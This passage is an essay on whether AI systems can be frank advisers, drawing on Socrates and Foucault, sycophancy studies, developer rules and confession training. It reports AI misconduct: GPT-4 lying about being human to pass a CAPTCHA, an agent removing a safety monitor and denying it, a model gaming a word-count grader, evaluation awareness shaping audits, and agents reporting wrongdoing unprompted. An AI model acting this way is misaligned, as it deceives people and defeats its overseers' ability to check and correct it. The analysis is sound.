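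Laches trusted Socrates because he had seen Socrates live up to his words at Delium. The nearest counterpart in an AI system is agreement between what a model says it values or would do and what it does. An ordinary chatbot does little besides talk, but it can still say that it values honesty and then lie.

Ren and colleagues compared how much different models valued honesty with how often they lied on MASK. They estimated how much each model valued various outcomes by asking about its preferences. They added 10 honest acts and 10 dishonest acts to 510 outcomes from earlier research. The honest acts included returning a lost wallet with all the cash still in it, and the dishonest acts included an AI telling a bank's representative that it was human. They measured how much a model valued honesty by subtracting the average value it gave the dishonest acts from the average it gave the honest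 ones.

Models that stated a stronger preference for honesty lied less. The correlation was −0.52 when the researchers included cases where a model had no consistent belief, and stronger when they excluded them. This is modest evidence that models' stated preferences are related to their behavior. But the correlation compares models with one another, so it doesn't show that any of them does what it says. A model could rank honesty above everything else and still lie a third of the time, as long as models that ranked it lower lied even more.

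For its audit of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used two other models as investigators. They carried out about 4,100 investigations, most with many separate conversations. One measure is "coherence between actions and views", or how well a model's descriptions of itself, especially of how it makes ethical decisions, match its behavior. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1's reasoning was slightly less faithful and legible than Opus 5's, and that Mythos 5.1 performed similarly to earlier models on the other measures in this group.

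The audit also found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to say it had finished a task when it hadn't. This is consistent with its poor result on MASK, because a model can be truthful about its own work and still be too ready to say something false when an operator asks for it. An employee can have the same two habits. The company was grading its own product, although it published the unflattering result along with the better one.

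When a model writes code, other people can inspect what the code does and compare it with what the model says about it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Fable 5.2 sometimes misdescribed what its own code did. The tests are from November 2026, and their author calls them very tentative.

Consistency alone isn't a virtue in an adviser. If a model said it would flatter users and then did, its words would match its deeds perfectly. Socrates impressed Laches because he spoke about virtue and his conduct was good as well as consistent with his words. A developer could also make a model more consistent by training it to describe itself more modestly, without otherwise changing its behavior. That would at least help users decide how far to trust it.

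Socrates was not being tested at Delium, but a model in an audit may well suspect that it is. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested or observed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal activity found that awareness of a test had shaped at least one of the model's choices in 43% of the audit's transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The system card gives little information about how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behavior, so readers can't tell whether Mythos 5.2 acts differently when it thinks nobody is checking.

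## Whether a trained system can speak freely and from duty

Foucault's parrhesiast speaks freely and from duty, so a prisoner who tells the truth under torture does not qualify. An AI system might not qualify either, however sincere it is, because its developer trained it to answer as it does.

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant whether to lend her brother $20,000 for a restaurant. His first two restaurants failed, and he never repaid what she lent him for them. The assistant could tell her that she probably won't get the money back. It could soften this by praising her generosity and suggesting a written agreement. Or it could decline to give an opinion because this is a family matter. Softening is common in such conversations. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, an Anthropic report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, found sycophantic behavior in 25% of conversations about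 relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

The model might produce any of the three answers, but that alone doesn't make it free, since a die can also land in different ways. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so one user may get the blunt answer and the next the soft one.

Torture is a poor comparison as well. A torturer has to overcome a prisoner's wish to stay silent, but nothing suggests that training overcame a wish in the model to spare the woman's feelings. Training made some answers more likely than others. A model trained to be candid therefore doesn't closely resemble either the free speaker or the compelled one.

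### A character that someone else made

D'Amato (2024), in *ChatGPT*, asks whether OpenAI's chatbot is a subject in Foucault's sense, someone who is shaped by power but can also resist it and remake himself. D'Amato grants that ChatGPT speaks, and that it can act when it has the tools. But he argues that it never resists, because it follows the patterns in its training, and that it can't work on its own character, because its values are "static, imposed". Foucault thought that discipline in institutions such as prisons helped form the inner lives of the people in them. OpenAI's contractors, by contrast, trained ChatGPT to tell users that it was only a language model without subjective experiences. D'Amato considers this a form of discipline aimed at preventing a subject from forming.

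D'Amato's main example comes from a safety test of GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep machines out. When he asked half-jokingly whether it was a robot, it told him it had a vision impairment. ChatGPT calls such a lie "generally unethical". D'Amato calls the mismatch "artificial hypocrisy" and attributes it to a lack of reflexivity, since the model couldn't use what it had learned about ethics to examine and change its own conduct.

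Part of D'Amato's argument is out of date, because it concerns the ChatGPT of 2023, and newer models reason at length before they answer and don't always conform. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure in October that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. This was a kind of resistance, but removing a monitor and lying about it is nearly the opposite of frank speech. The charge of hypocrisy is also too weak to support D'Amato's argument, because plenty of people who condemn lying also lie.

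The point about self-formation has held up better. A model can change its mind during a conversation, but the next user normally gets the same weights. What it concluded about honesty while talking to the woman does not affect what it tells anyone else unless the developer trains on the conversation or the product carries it over as a memory.

D'Amato also cites the philosophers Hakli and Mäkelä, who argue that machines can't be responsible for what they do because they got their values from engineers and didn't arrive at them authentically. The obvious reply is that nobody chooses their first values. Adults spend years praising children for telling the truth and scolding them for lying. A woman who can't bring herself to flatter her brother may owe that entirely to her grandmother, but few people would say that her grandmother is forcing her to speak.

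Dion's life supports this reply but also shows its limits. Plutarch says that Dion grew up with the servile habits of a tyrant's court and changed when he met Plato. Other people were responsible for his upbringing and, to a large extent, for his conversion. But Dion could compare the two ways of living, and he held to the second when the younger Dionysius's courtiers turned against him. D'Amato finds nothing like this in ChatGPT. Upbringing is also much less precise than training. A developer whose model turns out too blunt can return to an earlier version and train it differently, which parents can't do with a son.

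A settled character doesn't take away a speaker's freedom. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible for an act even if he could not have done otherwise. Socrates told his jury that he was unable to live quietly. If that made him unfree, the most committed parrhesiasts would be the least free, which can't be what Foucault meant. So the fact that training makes a model's candor almost certain doesn't show that the model isn't speaking freely.

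What can change the model's answer matters more. If the woman adds that her brother has in fact repaid the first loan in full, the assistant should be more hopeful about the new one. Suppose she adds instead that she has already promised him the money and would love to hear that it will be fine. His chances of repaying her haven't changed, so the assistant's estimate shouldn't either, although it might put it more gently. If the estimate rises anyway, her wishes are determining what the assistant tells her. An assistant that changes its answer only for good reasons is free in a modest sense, because the listener can't pressure it into saying something else.

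This wouldn't satisfy D'Amato, since a developer could train that pattern into a model and later train it out again. D'Amato wants researchers to build AI systems with bodies to look after, imagination and the ability to reform their own conduct. Such systems would negotiate norms with people, and people might have to change some of their own norms. These systems would be much closer to Foucault's free speaker. But a system that can revise its values might also decide that candor was a mistake, and nobody knows how to rule that out.

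### Duty as developers write it

Developers have chosen to give models more room for judgment while keeping final authority themselves. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that an honest model, in this sense, gives a true account of its knowledge, its actions and its doubts.

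The rule against sycophancy is that a model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. An earlier version of the Spec, from February 2025, called more vividly for "a firm sounding board" instead of "a sponge that doles out praise", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes OpenAI's guidance on unwelcome information that nobody has asked for. OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to "overlooked consequences" or a chance to think again. For example, if a user is sending an angry email, the model can mention that he might later regret it, but it must not treat its guess about what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made. Mowshowitz summarizes this as warning people that they are being idiots and then letting them be idiots.

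The woman's assistant should therefore mention the two unpaid loans, then help her draft the agreement if she still wants to lend the money. Plato was in a similar position at Syracuse, where he could tell Dionysius how tyrants live but couldn't make him live differently. OpenAI wants the model to raise such points "when appropriate", a weak qualification because a timid model could take it as permission to say nothing.

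OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. In March, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced a set of tests that OpenAI built to measure how well its models follow the Spec.

Most of the Spec's rules are defaults that other people can change. Each rule and instruction has a level of authority, which OpenAI (2025) set out in the version of October 2025. The Spec has changed several times since then, but Mowshowitz found that the latest rewrite left the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. (OpenAI's word for an operator is "developer".)

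| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies | Nobody, unless OpenAI rewrites the rule |
| System | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Developer | Operators, or defaults in the Spec | Operators can replace the defaults |
| User | Users, or defaults in the Spec | Users and operators can replace the defaults, if they do so explicitly |
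| Guideline | The Spec | Users and operators, even by implication |

A user who asks for the voice of a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing, but truthfulness is harder to override. LLMBase's *OpenAI Model Spec evolves into comprehensive framework for AI behavior* explains that tone can shift with context, while changing the default of truthfulness takes an explicit instruction from the user. That description fits a user-level default, which an operator could also change.

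OpenAI holds itself to a stricter standard in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It has promised that customization in these products will never override any rule ranked above a guideline, so choosing a cheerful personality shouldn't make ChatGPT less truthful. The promise has an exception for adapting to local law, which governments that dislike a chatbot's answers would use to apply pressure.

OpenAI encourages operators to follow the same principle but doesn't require it. It gives them broad latitude because it trusts that businesses with overly restrictive rules will lose customers to competitors. The argument is plausible for an assistant that refuses to discuss anything useful, but much weaker for one that flatters. Users in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred the flattering model, so an operator that made its assistant less candid might gain customers.

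On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft of its Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which covers its own models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft wants the code to guide development in 2027 and beyond. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task if the only alternative is to work around the rules.

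The rule that failure is acceptable could also help candor, because it leaves a model with less to gain from hiding failure. Training that rewards a model for finishing by any means will also reward it for falsely reporting that it has finished.

### Whether a superior can switch off a duty

Suppose a hospital orders a nurse not to tell a patient that he received the wrong drug. She now has reason to fear for her job, but she still owes the patient the truth, and she wrongs him if she obeys. Foucault's parrhesiast has the same kind of duty, one that holds even when a superior wants silence. An honesty rule that an operator can override is, in Foucault's terms, a standing order. When an operator overrides one of the Spec's defaults, any duty to follow it ends, and a model that then flatters users is following its instructions correctly.

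Root-level rules are sturdier because neither operators nor users can cancel them, though OpenAI still can. In the October rewrite, OpenAI moved the rule "Control and communicate side effects" from the root level to the user level. Communicating side effects is a form of candor. For example, an AI might tell a user that tidying her folders will delete the only copy of her tax records. Mowshowitz regretted the change, although an AI model he consulted predicted it would make no functional difference.

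A duty can come from a superior and still be real. Socrates told the jury that a god had stationed him in Athens to question people, just as his commanders had stationed him at Delium. His orders bound him because the Athenians he criticized couldn't cancel them. An AI assistant is in a weaker position when it needs to criticize its own developer, because the developer writes its orders.

OpenAI has partly addressed this problem. Mowshowitz reports that its models should flag any disagreement with decisions about them. OpenAI also wants them to take the same approach to its instructions, including those in the Spec, as to a user's, so a model could properly tell the company that one of its rules was a mistake. This resembles a parrhesiastic pact, and like Pentheus's promise to the herdsman, it lasts only as long as the stronger party keeps it.

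Switching candor off is sometimes harmless. People can usually waive what others owe them, so a bridegroom with ten minutes left before his speech may ask for only encouragement, and an assistant that listed his weaker jokes would be tactless. But an operator who turns off candor without telling users is waiving something that is owed to the users. Even the bridegroom's waiver has limits. If he mentions that his chest hurts and his left arm is numb, the assistant should tell him to call an ambulance.

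Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec, which consists of principles and rules of action, with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue. The Greeks also treated frankness as a character trait. A trait ought to be harder than a rule to override with one line in a system prompt, although a developer could still train it away.

### Whom an assistant owes the truth

An assistant's duties are harder to determine when it works for one person and talks to another. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that users may not know what instructions an operator has given, and that users and operators may have different goals.

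A company may limit what its AI assistant discusses, but it isn't entitled to have the assistant mislead the people who rely on it. Suppose a property company uses an assistant to answer tenants' questions and has told it not to discuss rents. A tenant asks whether her rent is above the market rate. The assistant can reasonably withhold the company's figures, provided it tells her that it can't discuss rents, so she knows to ask someone else. It shouldn't tell her that she has a bargain when it has no reason to think so.

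The same tenant then writes that the flame in her gas boiler has turned yellow and she has had a headache all day. Both can be signs of carbon monoxide. The assistant should tell her to get outside and call the gas emergency line, whatever the company has said about maintenance. OpenAI has committed to giving people easy access to safety-critical information in its own products. It only encourages operators to do the same, reasoning that its principles for those products may not make sense in every case. That is true of some of the principles, but it is hard to think of a good reason for an operator to keep this warning from a tenant.

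Her neighbors may be in danger too, if the same engineer serviced every boiler in the building. They haven't asked the assistant anything, and it may have no way to reach them. It can tell the property company that someone needs to check the other boilers today. If the manager says the inspection can wait until spring, the assistant can tell him plainly that he is wrong and refuse to write a notice telling tenants the boilers are safe. Writing to the tenants behind his back would be different, because the assistant would be replacing his decision with its own.

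OpenAI's Spec separates objecting to a restriction from getting around it. Mowshowitz reports that, under the Spec, a model should actively support oversight, correction and shutdown, and keep its actions easy to follow while it objects. It should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step or taking an indirect route. The OpenAI agent that removed its safety monitor did the opposite, when it could have reported that the monitor was interfering with its work and asked what to do.

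### Why Socrates stayed in prison

A person can submit to the people he criticizes and still be a serious critic. Socrates is the best example. In 399 BC an Athenian jury convicted him of impiety and corrupting the young. In Plato's *Apology*, he tells the jurors that if they offered to release him on condition that he gave up philosophy, he would obey the god rather than them. Athenian law let a convicted man propose his own penalty, and Socrates suggested free meals for life at public expense, an honor Athens gave to Olympic victors. He then offered a fine, which his friends guaranteed, but the jury sentenced him to death.

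In the *Crito*, Socrates is in prison when his friend Crito arrives with a plan for him to escape. Socrates refuses, imagining the laws of Athens reminding him that he has lived under them for seventy years, and could have left the city at any time or proposed exile at his trial. On this argument, a citizen must either persuade the city that it is wrong or do what it orders.

Readers have long wondered how Socrates could accept this principle when he would have defied an order to stop philosophizing. The most natural answer is that he would have disobeyed openly and accepted the penalty. He never hid his questioning from the authorities or used force or bribery to escape the consequences. His submission also made his criticism more believable, since nobody could say he had attacked the Athenians to save himself.

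Socrates had behaved in a similar way when he refused to arrest Leon of Salamis. The Thirty, the junta that ruled Athens in 404 and 403 BC, ordered him and four other men to make the arrest. The others went to Salamis, and Socrates went home. In Plato's account he doesn't mention warning Leon or trying to stop the others, and Leon died. Open refusal keeps the speaker from taking part in a wrong, but it may not save anyone.

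An AI system that objects to an instruction, refuses to do something harmful and still accepts shutdown would be following Socrates' example fairly closely. Accepting retraining goes further, because the Athenians could kill Socrates but couldn't turn him into a man who enjoyed flattering them, and a developer can do something close to that to a model. There is a good reason to allow this, since nobody can yet verify that a model's values are sound, and a model with bad values might object to correction as eloquently as one with good values. But a developer could use the same power to correct a dishonest model or to silence an honest one. If a model accepts every correction, nobody can tell from its acceptance whether it has been corrected or silenced.

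### AI agents that report wrongdoing

The case for bypassing the person in charge is strongest when that person is committing a crime. For example, an AI agent reconciling a company's accounts might find that the finance director has been stealing from the pension fund. Telling only him would alert him that the theft had been discovered.

Agents in tests have sometimes reported wrongdoing on their own initiative. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) describes recent evaluations of this behavior, including WhistleBench, a test that varied the task's difficulty and moral framing and the agent's instructions and tools.

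One argument for allowing agents to contact outsiders is that they increasingly read records that no employee will ever look at. If an agent keeps quiet about pension fraud, nobody may find out until the money is gone. People also admire human whistleblowers who report corrupt managers to the authorities, and an agent with the same evidence seems to have the same reason to act. Socrates' refusal to help arrest Leon of Salamis also supports the argument, because it did not save Leon.

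The best argument on the other side is that even a very accurate agent would accuse many innocent people. An agent usually sees only part of the record, so a legitimate transfer may look like theft if the board's approval is in someone else's email. Suppose agents handle a million sets of accounts, and 100 of them contain serious fraud. If the agents report 95 of the frauds and wrongly report one in every thousand honest sets, they make 95 correct reports and about 1,000 false ones, so roughly 9% of the reports are right. An employee can make the same mistake, but she usually knows her colleagues and can ask around before she accuses anyone.

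Outsiders could also exploit an agent known to report crimes by planting forged invoices where it would find them. An agent that suspects it is being tested might send an accusation without enough care, and the email could reach a real newspaper. OpenAI's Spec addresses part of this risk with a root-level rule that models should treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if a task shows signs of being a simulation. The agent also can't be held accountable for a false accusation, whereas an employee who makes one may lose her job or face a lawsuit, which gives her a reason to check the evidence first.

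Companies could avoid much of this conflict by deciding in advance where an agent should report its suspicions. If a company has authorized reports to an audit committee that the finance director doesn't control, an agent that sends one is respecting the company's authority. False alarms would also do less harm. A thousand of them, spread over many companies, would take up some of their auditors' time, whereas a thousand emails to the police or the press could wreck innocent people's careers.

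No such channel will help in a small business whose owner is the thief. The agent can still refuse to continue, tell the owner why, and decline to falsify anything. If an investigator with proper authority later questions it, it can answer truthfully. Some owners will switch to a more compliant system and keep stealing, and people will lose their pensions as a result. For now, that harm seems worth accepting, given how many of the accusations would be false.

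## What an AI counterpart to frank speech would require

An AI agent that finds fraud needs somewhere to report it, but most people who consult an assistant just need it to tell them what is wrong with their own plans. Researchers have suggested several ways to build an assistant that would do this, often drawing on Socrates.

### Proposals for less agreeable AI

In *Antagonistic AI*, Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) made the most extreme proposal. They think disagreeable, interrupting or even rude AI systems could sometimes help people test their ideas, change bad habits or get used to hostility. They tried this on themselves first. One of their tools, Debbie Downer, harshly criticizes any idea it receives, and one of the three kept using it regularly for brainstorming. Another told a chatbot about a personal difficulty and put down the phone after it replied that there were better things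 to do than think about it. The experiments also produced some terrible advice, such as when Llama-2 told one of them that quitting smoking was a stupid idea.

They then held a two-hour workshop where 17 people invented antagonistic products. One product would step in when its user was about to overspend on food delivery. Another would play a hostile listener so that young people could practice coming out. Cai and colleagues recommend that users opt in, control how antagonistic the system is and have an emergency stop. They admit they have no rigorous evidence of benefits. Debbie Downer also has a basic weakness as a critic, because it attacks good and bad ideas alike.

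In *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, published in Communications of the ACM, the Microsoft researcher Advait Sarkar proposed a milder role for AI, that of "provocateur". The system would point out thin arguments and hidden assumptions in a user's report, and prompt the user to consider whether it was worth writing at all, rather than draft it for them. A spreadsheet might prompt its user to state the assumptions behind a sales projection. Sarkar expected constant criticism to frustrate people, and left open how many challenges a system should make and when.

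In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on 24 people who were using AI to draw up shortlists. The AI suggested criteria for ranking the items, and some participants also saw a short critique of each suggestion's risks or biases. The critiques prompted critical thinking. People's reactions to them depended on factors such as how urgent the task was, how much they already knew and whether they could do anything about the problem. The study examined people's experience, so it doesn't establish that the critiques led to better shortlists. The critiques also targeted the AI's own suggestions, which is easier to accept than criticism of one's own.

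*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) emphasizes judgment over disagreement, arguing that wisdom depends largely on metacognition, the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. One example is a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. The paper favors teaching AI systems good reasoning strategies instead of the "right" values, since people disagree about values and change them over time. A developer might first train a model to recognize when a situation calls for humility, and then to act humbly.

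This proposal comes closest to what Philodemus wanted from a frank teacher, who needed judgment about the particular pupil and the right moment. But it included no experiment, and Johnson and colleagues concede that wisdom is difficult to test because the tester has to assess the reasoning as well as the result.

### AI as devil's advocate

Later experiments put AI critics into group discussions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three strangers choose the best of three job candidates by text chat. Each person had some facts that the other two lacked, and each person's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool them to find the best one. In two-thirds of the groups, an AI facilitator summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when a consensus seemed to be forming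 too quickly. It couldn't see the candidates' ratings and didn't know who was best.

All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of the groups with an AI facilitator, compared with 32.6% of the groups without one. The result was the same whether the AI addressed the whole group or messaged each member privately. The experiment didn't test the devil's advocate separately, so the summaries and prompts may have caused most of the improvement.

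An AI that objects whenever people agree isn't a frank speaker, because it has no view of its own. It would object whether or not the group was right, so its objection isn't evidence that the group is wrong. The objection helps mainly by prompting someone to mention a fact that the others didn't have.

Dissent is harder when some members of a group outrank others. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people into groups of four, with three playing senior colleagues and one playing a junior who favored a different choice. In one version, an AI posted its own counterarguments. In another, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it paraphrased and posted as if they were its own.

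Juniors were more satisfied when the AI made its own arguments, and one said it meant not being the only one who stood out. A junior in an earlier study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), said something similar, though another thought the AI wasn't worth the effort if the outcome didn't change. Juniors felt less safe in the discussion when the AI relayed their messages, with an average safety rating of 3.17, compared with 4.25 without any AI. Some seniors had dismissed the messages because a machine had posted them. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. Overall, groups made the choice the seniors preferred about 80% of the time.

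The relay reduced the junior's risk by concealing the junior's identity. A frank speaker openly stands behind an opinion, which may be partly why people listen. A company that wants an AI's objections to matter probably needs a rule that the seniors must answer each one before they vote.

### Criticism on request

*Can AI become our Socrates?* (2025), a Korean paper on AI criticism and parrhesia, argues that neither antagonistic AI nor wise AI could do what Socrates did. It starts from the premise that chatbots already influence how people communicate. It argues that preference training aligns chatbots with the values that Western capitalist culture promotes, so they put satisfying the user first, always stay polite and avoid sensitive but important subjects such as politics, economics and religion.

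The paper's main claim is that flattering and antagonistic AI both prioritize satisfying the user's desires. An antagonistic AI makes users uncomfortable, but only when they want it, and only in the way and to the degree they want. Whether they ask for flattery or criticism, they get what they want immediately and without risk. A chatbot can give Socratic answers, but it can't convey the goodwill and courage with which Socrates risked his life to make others see their ignorance and wrongdoing. People can acquire those virtues only from each other, by dealing with people who try to shape their own lives and don't just follow desire, convention or somebody else.

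The safeguards in *Antagonistic AI* support this objection because they let the user decide whether to start, how harsh the system should be and when to stop. The people who most need criticism may never turn it on. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal situation with three unlabeled AIs, one affirming, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

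Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of AI personalities probably won't be enough to prevent sycophancy. That seems right, although they set the challenging AI to question people's views in every conversation. Some people who rejected it may have disliked the constant arguing but would have welcomed a justified warning.

The Korean paper's objection is weaker against wise AI. Johnson and colleagues don't propose a dial for criticism, and a system with good judgment might speak up without being asked. But they also suggest that developers could train it on whether people find its explanations acceptable, which might reward flattery.

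Asking for criticism doesn't make it worthless. Galen told his readers to find a critic, and the generals in the *Laches* agreed to let Socrates question them. They didn't choose what he would find, just as a patient who asks for a blood test doesn't choose the result. The objection applies when the user's wishes decide what the criticism says, but an assistant can fulfill a request for the truth without giving the answer the user hopes for.

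Someone about to sign a bad lease needs a warning more than she needs courage, though the paper may well be right that nobody can learn courage from a chatbot.

### Criticism that the user can't switch off

A developer could try to meet the objection by making some criticism unavoidable. Suppose a man asks an assistant for the quickest route for a six-hour drive, and mentions that his new sleeping pills leave him groggy until noon. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* includes questions that test whether a model tends to answer logistical requests like this one while ignoring a risk the user has mentioned. If the assistant warned the man regardless of his settings, he could hardly have chosen the warning to suit himself.

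A warning that users can't switch off would still serve the developer's preferences. Removing the switch gives the developer more control over what people hear without making the assistant a free critic, and a developer could use that control to lecture adults about their diet or religion. A worker whose employer makes her use an assistant also can't walk away from it the way people could walk away from Socrates, as Euthyphro does in the dialogue named after him.

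Compulsory criticism can be a burden even when accurate. A woman who left a career in law to write poetry already knows that poets earn very little. If an assistant told her so whenever she wanted help with a stanza, it would waste her time and treat her choice as a mistake. *Drag or Traction* (2026) found that some designers called deliberate friction in an AI tool "liberating", while others experienced it only as a drag.

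A reasonable compromise would let users control the tone and turn off advice about taste and ambition, but not warnings about serious dangers they may have overlooked. The assistant would mention each danger once and then help. The user would lose a few seconds and still make the decision. "Serious" is hard to define, though, and a developer that worries about lawsuits will be tempted to include almost everything. Publishing the list of compulsory warnings would at least let people object to it.

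### The pact as a design problem

Pentheus could make the parrhesiastic pact on his own because he was the one the herdsman feared. Several parties can make an AI system less frank, so each would have to promise something different. A user could agree to read a serious objection before overruling it. An operator could agree that its instructions about tone don't stop the system from pointing out dangerous mistakes.

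The developer's promise matters most, because training affects everyone who uses the model. The developer could promise that accurate bad news won't lower a model's score. That would be hard to guarantee, because users press the same thumbs-down button for a false alarm as for a correct but annoying warning. The developer would need to check whether the warning was correct before counting the vote.

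The promise not to punish frank speech would make it less likely that listeners' displeasure will train accurate criticism out of the next version of the model, whether or not a low score harms the model itself. Unlike Pentheus, a developer can build the promise into the procedure, so that keeping it doesn't depend on anyone's mood.

### How confession training works

OpenAI has tried this for one kind of bad news, a model's report of its own faults. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of its model GPT-5 Thinking. The training works as follows:

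1. The model answers a request, and a reward scores the answer as usual for correctness, helpfulness, style and so on.
2. A system message asks for a confession. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and mentions anything it was unsure about.
3. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness.
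4. That score affects only the confession. Admitting a fault can't lower the score of the original answer, and denying it can't raise it.

In one example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the letter and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could fool a grader that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model wrote that the first sentence didn't appear to have 12 words and that it had failed to follow the instruction.

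Across tests meant to provoke bad behavior, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That percentage is of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke its instructions. If it did so in 44% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess one violation in ten. OpenAI says most failures to confess came from confusion, such as when the model didn't detect its mistake.

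In a follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the method to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward and keep whatever it gained by cheating. They allow that the judge of the confession can be fooled. Suppose a false denial convinces the judge half the time, while an honest admission with evidence does so 80% of the time. If convincing the judge earns one point, lying earns 0.5 points on average and honesty earns 0.8, so training favors honesty.

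The researchers tested this by using the same weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. As training went on, the trained model's answers misled the judge about their word counts more often, but its confessions became more accurate and eventually disclosed nearly all of its failures.

The method works only while it is easier to prove a fault than to get away with denying it. A more capable model might learn to predict which denials will pass, and a report that nothing went wrong can be as hard to check as the original work. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about, but not to what they didn't think to ask. *Split Personality Training* (2026) warns that confession training changes the same weights that produce ordinary answers and could in theory make those answers worse. It proposes putting the honest reporter in a separate add-on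 that is inactive while the model does its normal work.

Removing the penalty seems to produce candor without parrhesia. The confession is plain and unwelcome, but the model makes it on demand, with guaranteed immunity, and criticizes itself instead of its listener. It is closer to the novice monk's compulsory confession than to the voluntary kind Foucault counted as parrhesia. The immunity also covers only the score, so OpenAI can still use what it learns to change the model, just as Pentheus could act on the herdsman's news without breaking his promise.

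None of this makes the confession less useful to the person who wanted the letter, as long as she sees it. If only the developer reads it, she still has the false word counts.

Confession training also leaves out most of what people want from a frank adviser, because it concerns the model's conduct and not the user's. A developer could train the model to write a second report on the user's plan, scored only for finding serious flaws, while the main answer remained encouraging. This report would be harder to judge than a confession, because a model that has cheated can point to where it cheated, but there may be no such proof that a user's planned restaurant will fail.

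### Publishing requests to change answers

A promise about training doesn't stop a minister or a large customer from asking a company to change an answer. The Oversight Board's inquiry to 16 government agencies showed how little the public can find out about such requests. Companies could publish a register of official requests, listing the date, the agency, the law it cited, the answer it objected to and what the company did. The register should include informal requests, since a phone call from a minister can be as effective as a court order. Where a law forbids immediate disclosure, the company could publish the number of requests and release the details later.

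Such a register would embarrass governments that made unreasonable demands, and users would know which answers to check elsewhere. But it would miss any changes a company makes before anyone asks, based on a guess about what officials want. Asking the model the same political questions every month and publishing the replies would catch some of these changes.

Operators could do something similar on a smaller scale. A business that has told its assistant to be encouraging can say so in one line at the top of the page.

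### A business plan with a fatal flaw

Suppose a website for first-time business owners has told its assistant to be encouraging. A nurse uploads her plan to sell lunches to offices and asks the assistant to polish the introduction. On Friday she will quit her job and sign a three-year lease on a kitchen. Her spreadsheet shows a profit of $4 on each $11 lunch after $7 for food and packaging, but it leaves out the courier's charge of $5 a lunch, which is in a note on the plan's last page. She would therefore lose $1 on every lunch, or $2,000 a month at her target of 2,000 lunches, before paying any rent.

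A flattering answer might be: "I love this! Your passion for healthy food shines through, and offices are going to adore you. I've polished the introduction. You might also try a warmer font on the cover."

A harsh reply might be: "This is embarrassing. You lose money on every lunch, which anyone who can add would have noticed. You aren't fit to run a business, so keep your day job."

A frank assistant might reply, "I wouldn't sign the lease yet. The spreadsheet leaves out the courier. With delivery, each lunch costs you $12 and you sell it for $11, so selling more increases the loss. You could ask the courier for a price per trip instead of per lunch, or see whether offices would pay more. I've polished the introduction, but I would fix the numbers before showing it to anyone."

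Foucault's five marks separate the three answers fairly well:

| Mark | Flattering | Harsh | Frank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankness | No, it leaves out the loss | Yes | Yes |
| Truth | No, it implies that the plan is sound | The loss is real, but nothing supports the verdict on her ability | Yes, and she can check the sum |
| Danger | None | None | None |
| Criticism | Only of the font | Of her as well as the plan | Of the plan and the decision to sign |
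| Duty | None that it owes to her | Doubtful, since it gives her no help | It does what a conscientious adviser would do, but a trained model may not do it from duty |

The flattering answer contains some criticism, but it is the kind Plutarch's flatterer offered when he complained about the rough paper. The rubric in *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) penalizes answers that substitute praise for necessary criticism, as this one does. The assistant risks no more by insulting her than by praising her, and an operator could have asked for harshness as easily as for encouragement, so the harsh answer is not the bravest, even though it sounds that way.

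Even the frank answer falls short of a Greek standard, since it meets three of the marks, fails one, and may or may not meet the other. The nurse has no reason to mind, because she needs the courier's $5 and can verify it on her own last page without knowing whether the assistant was brave or dutiful.

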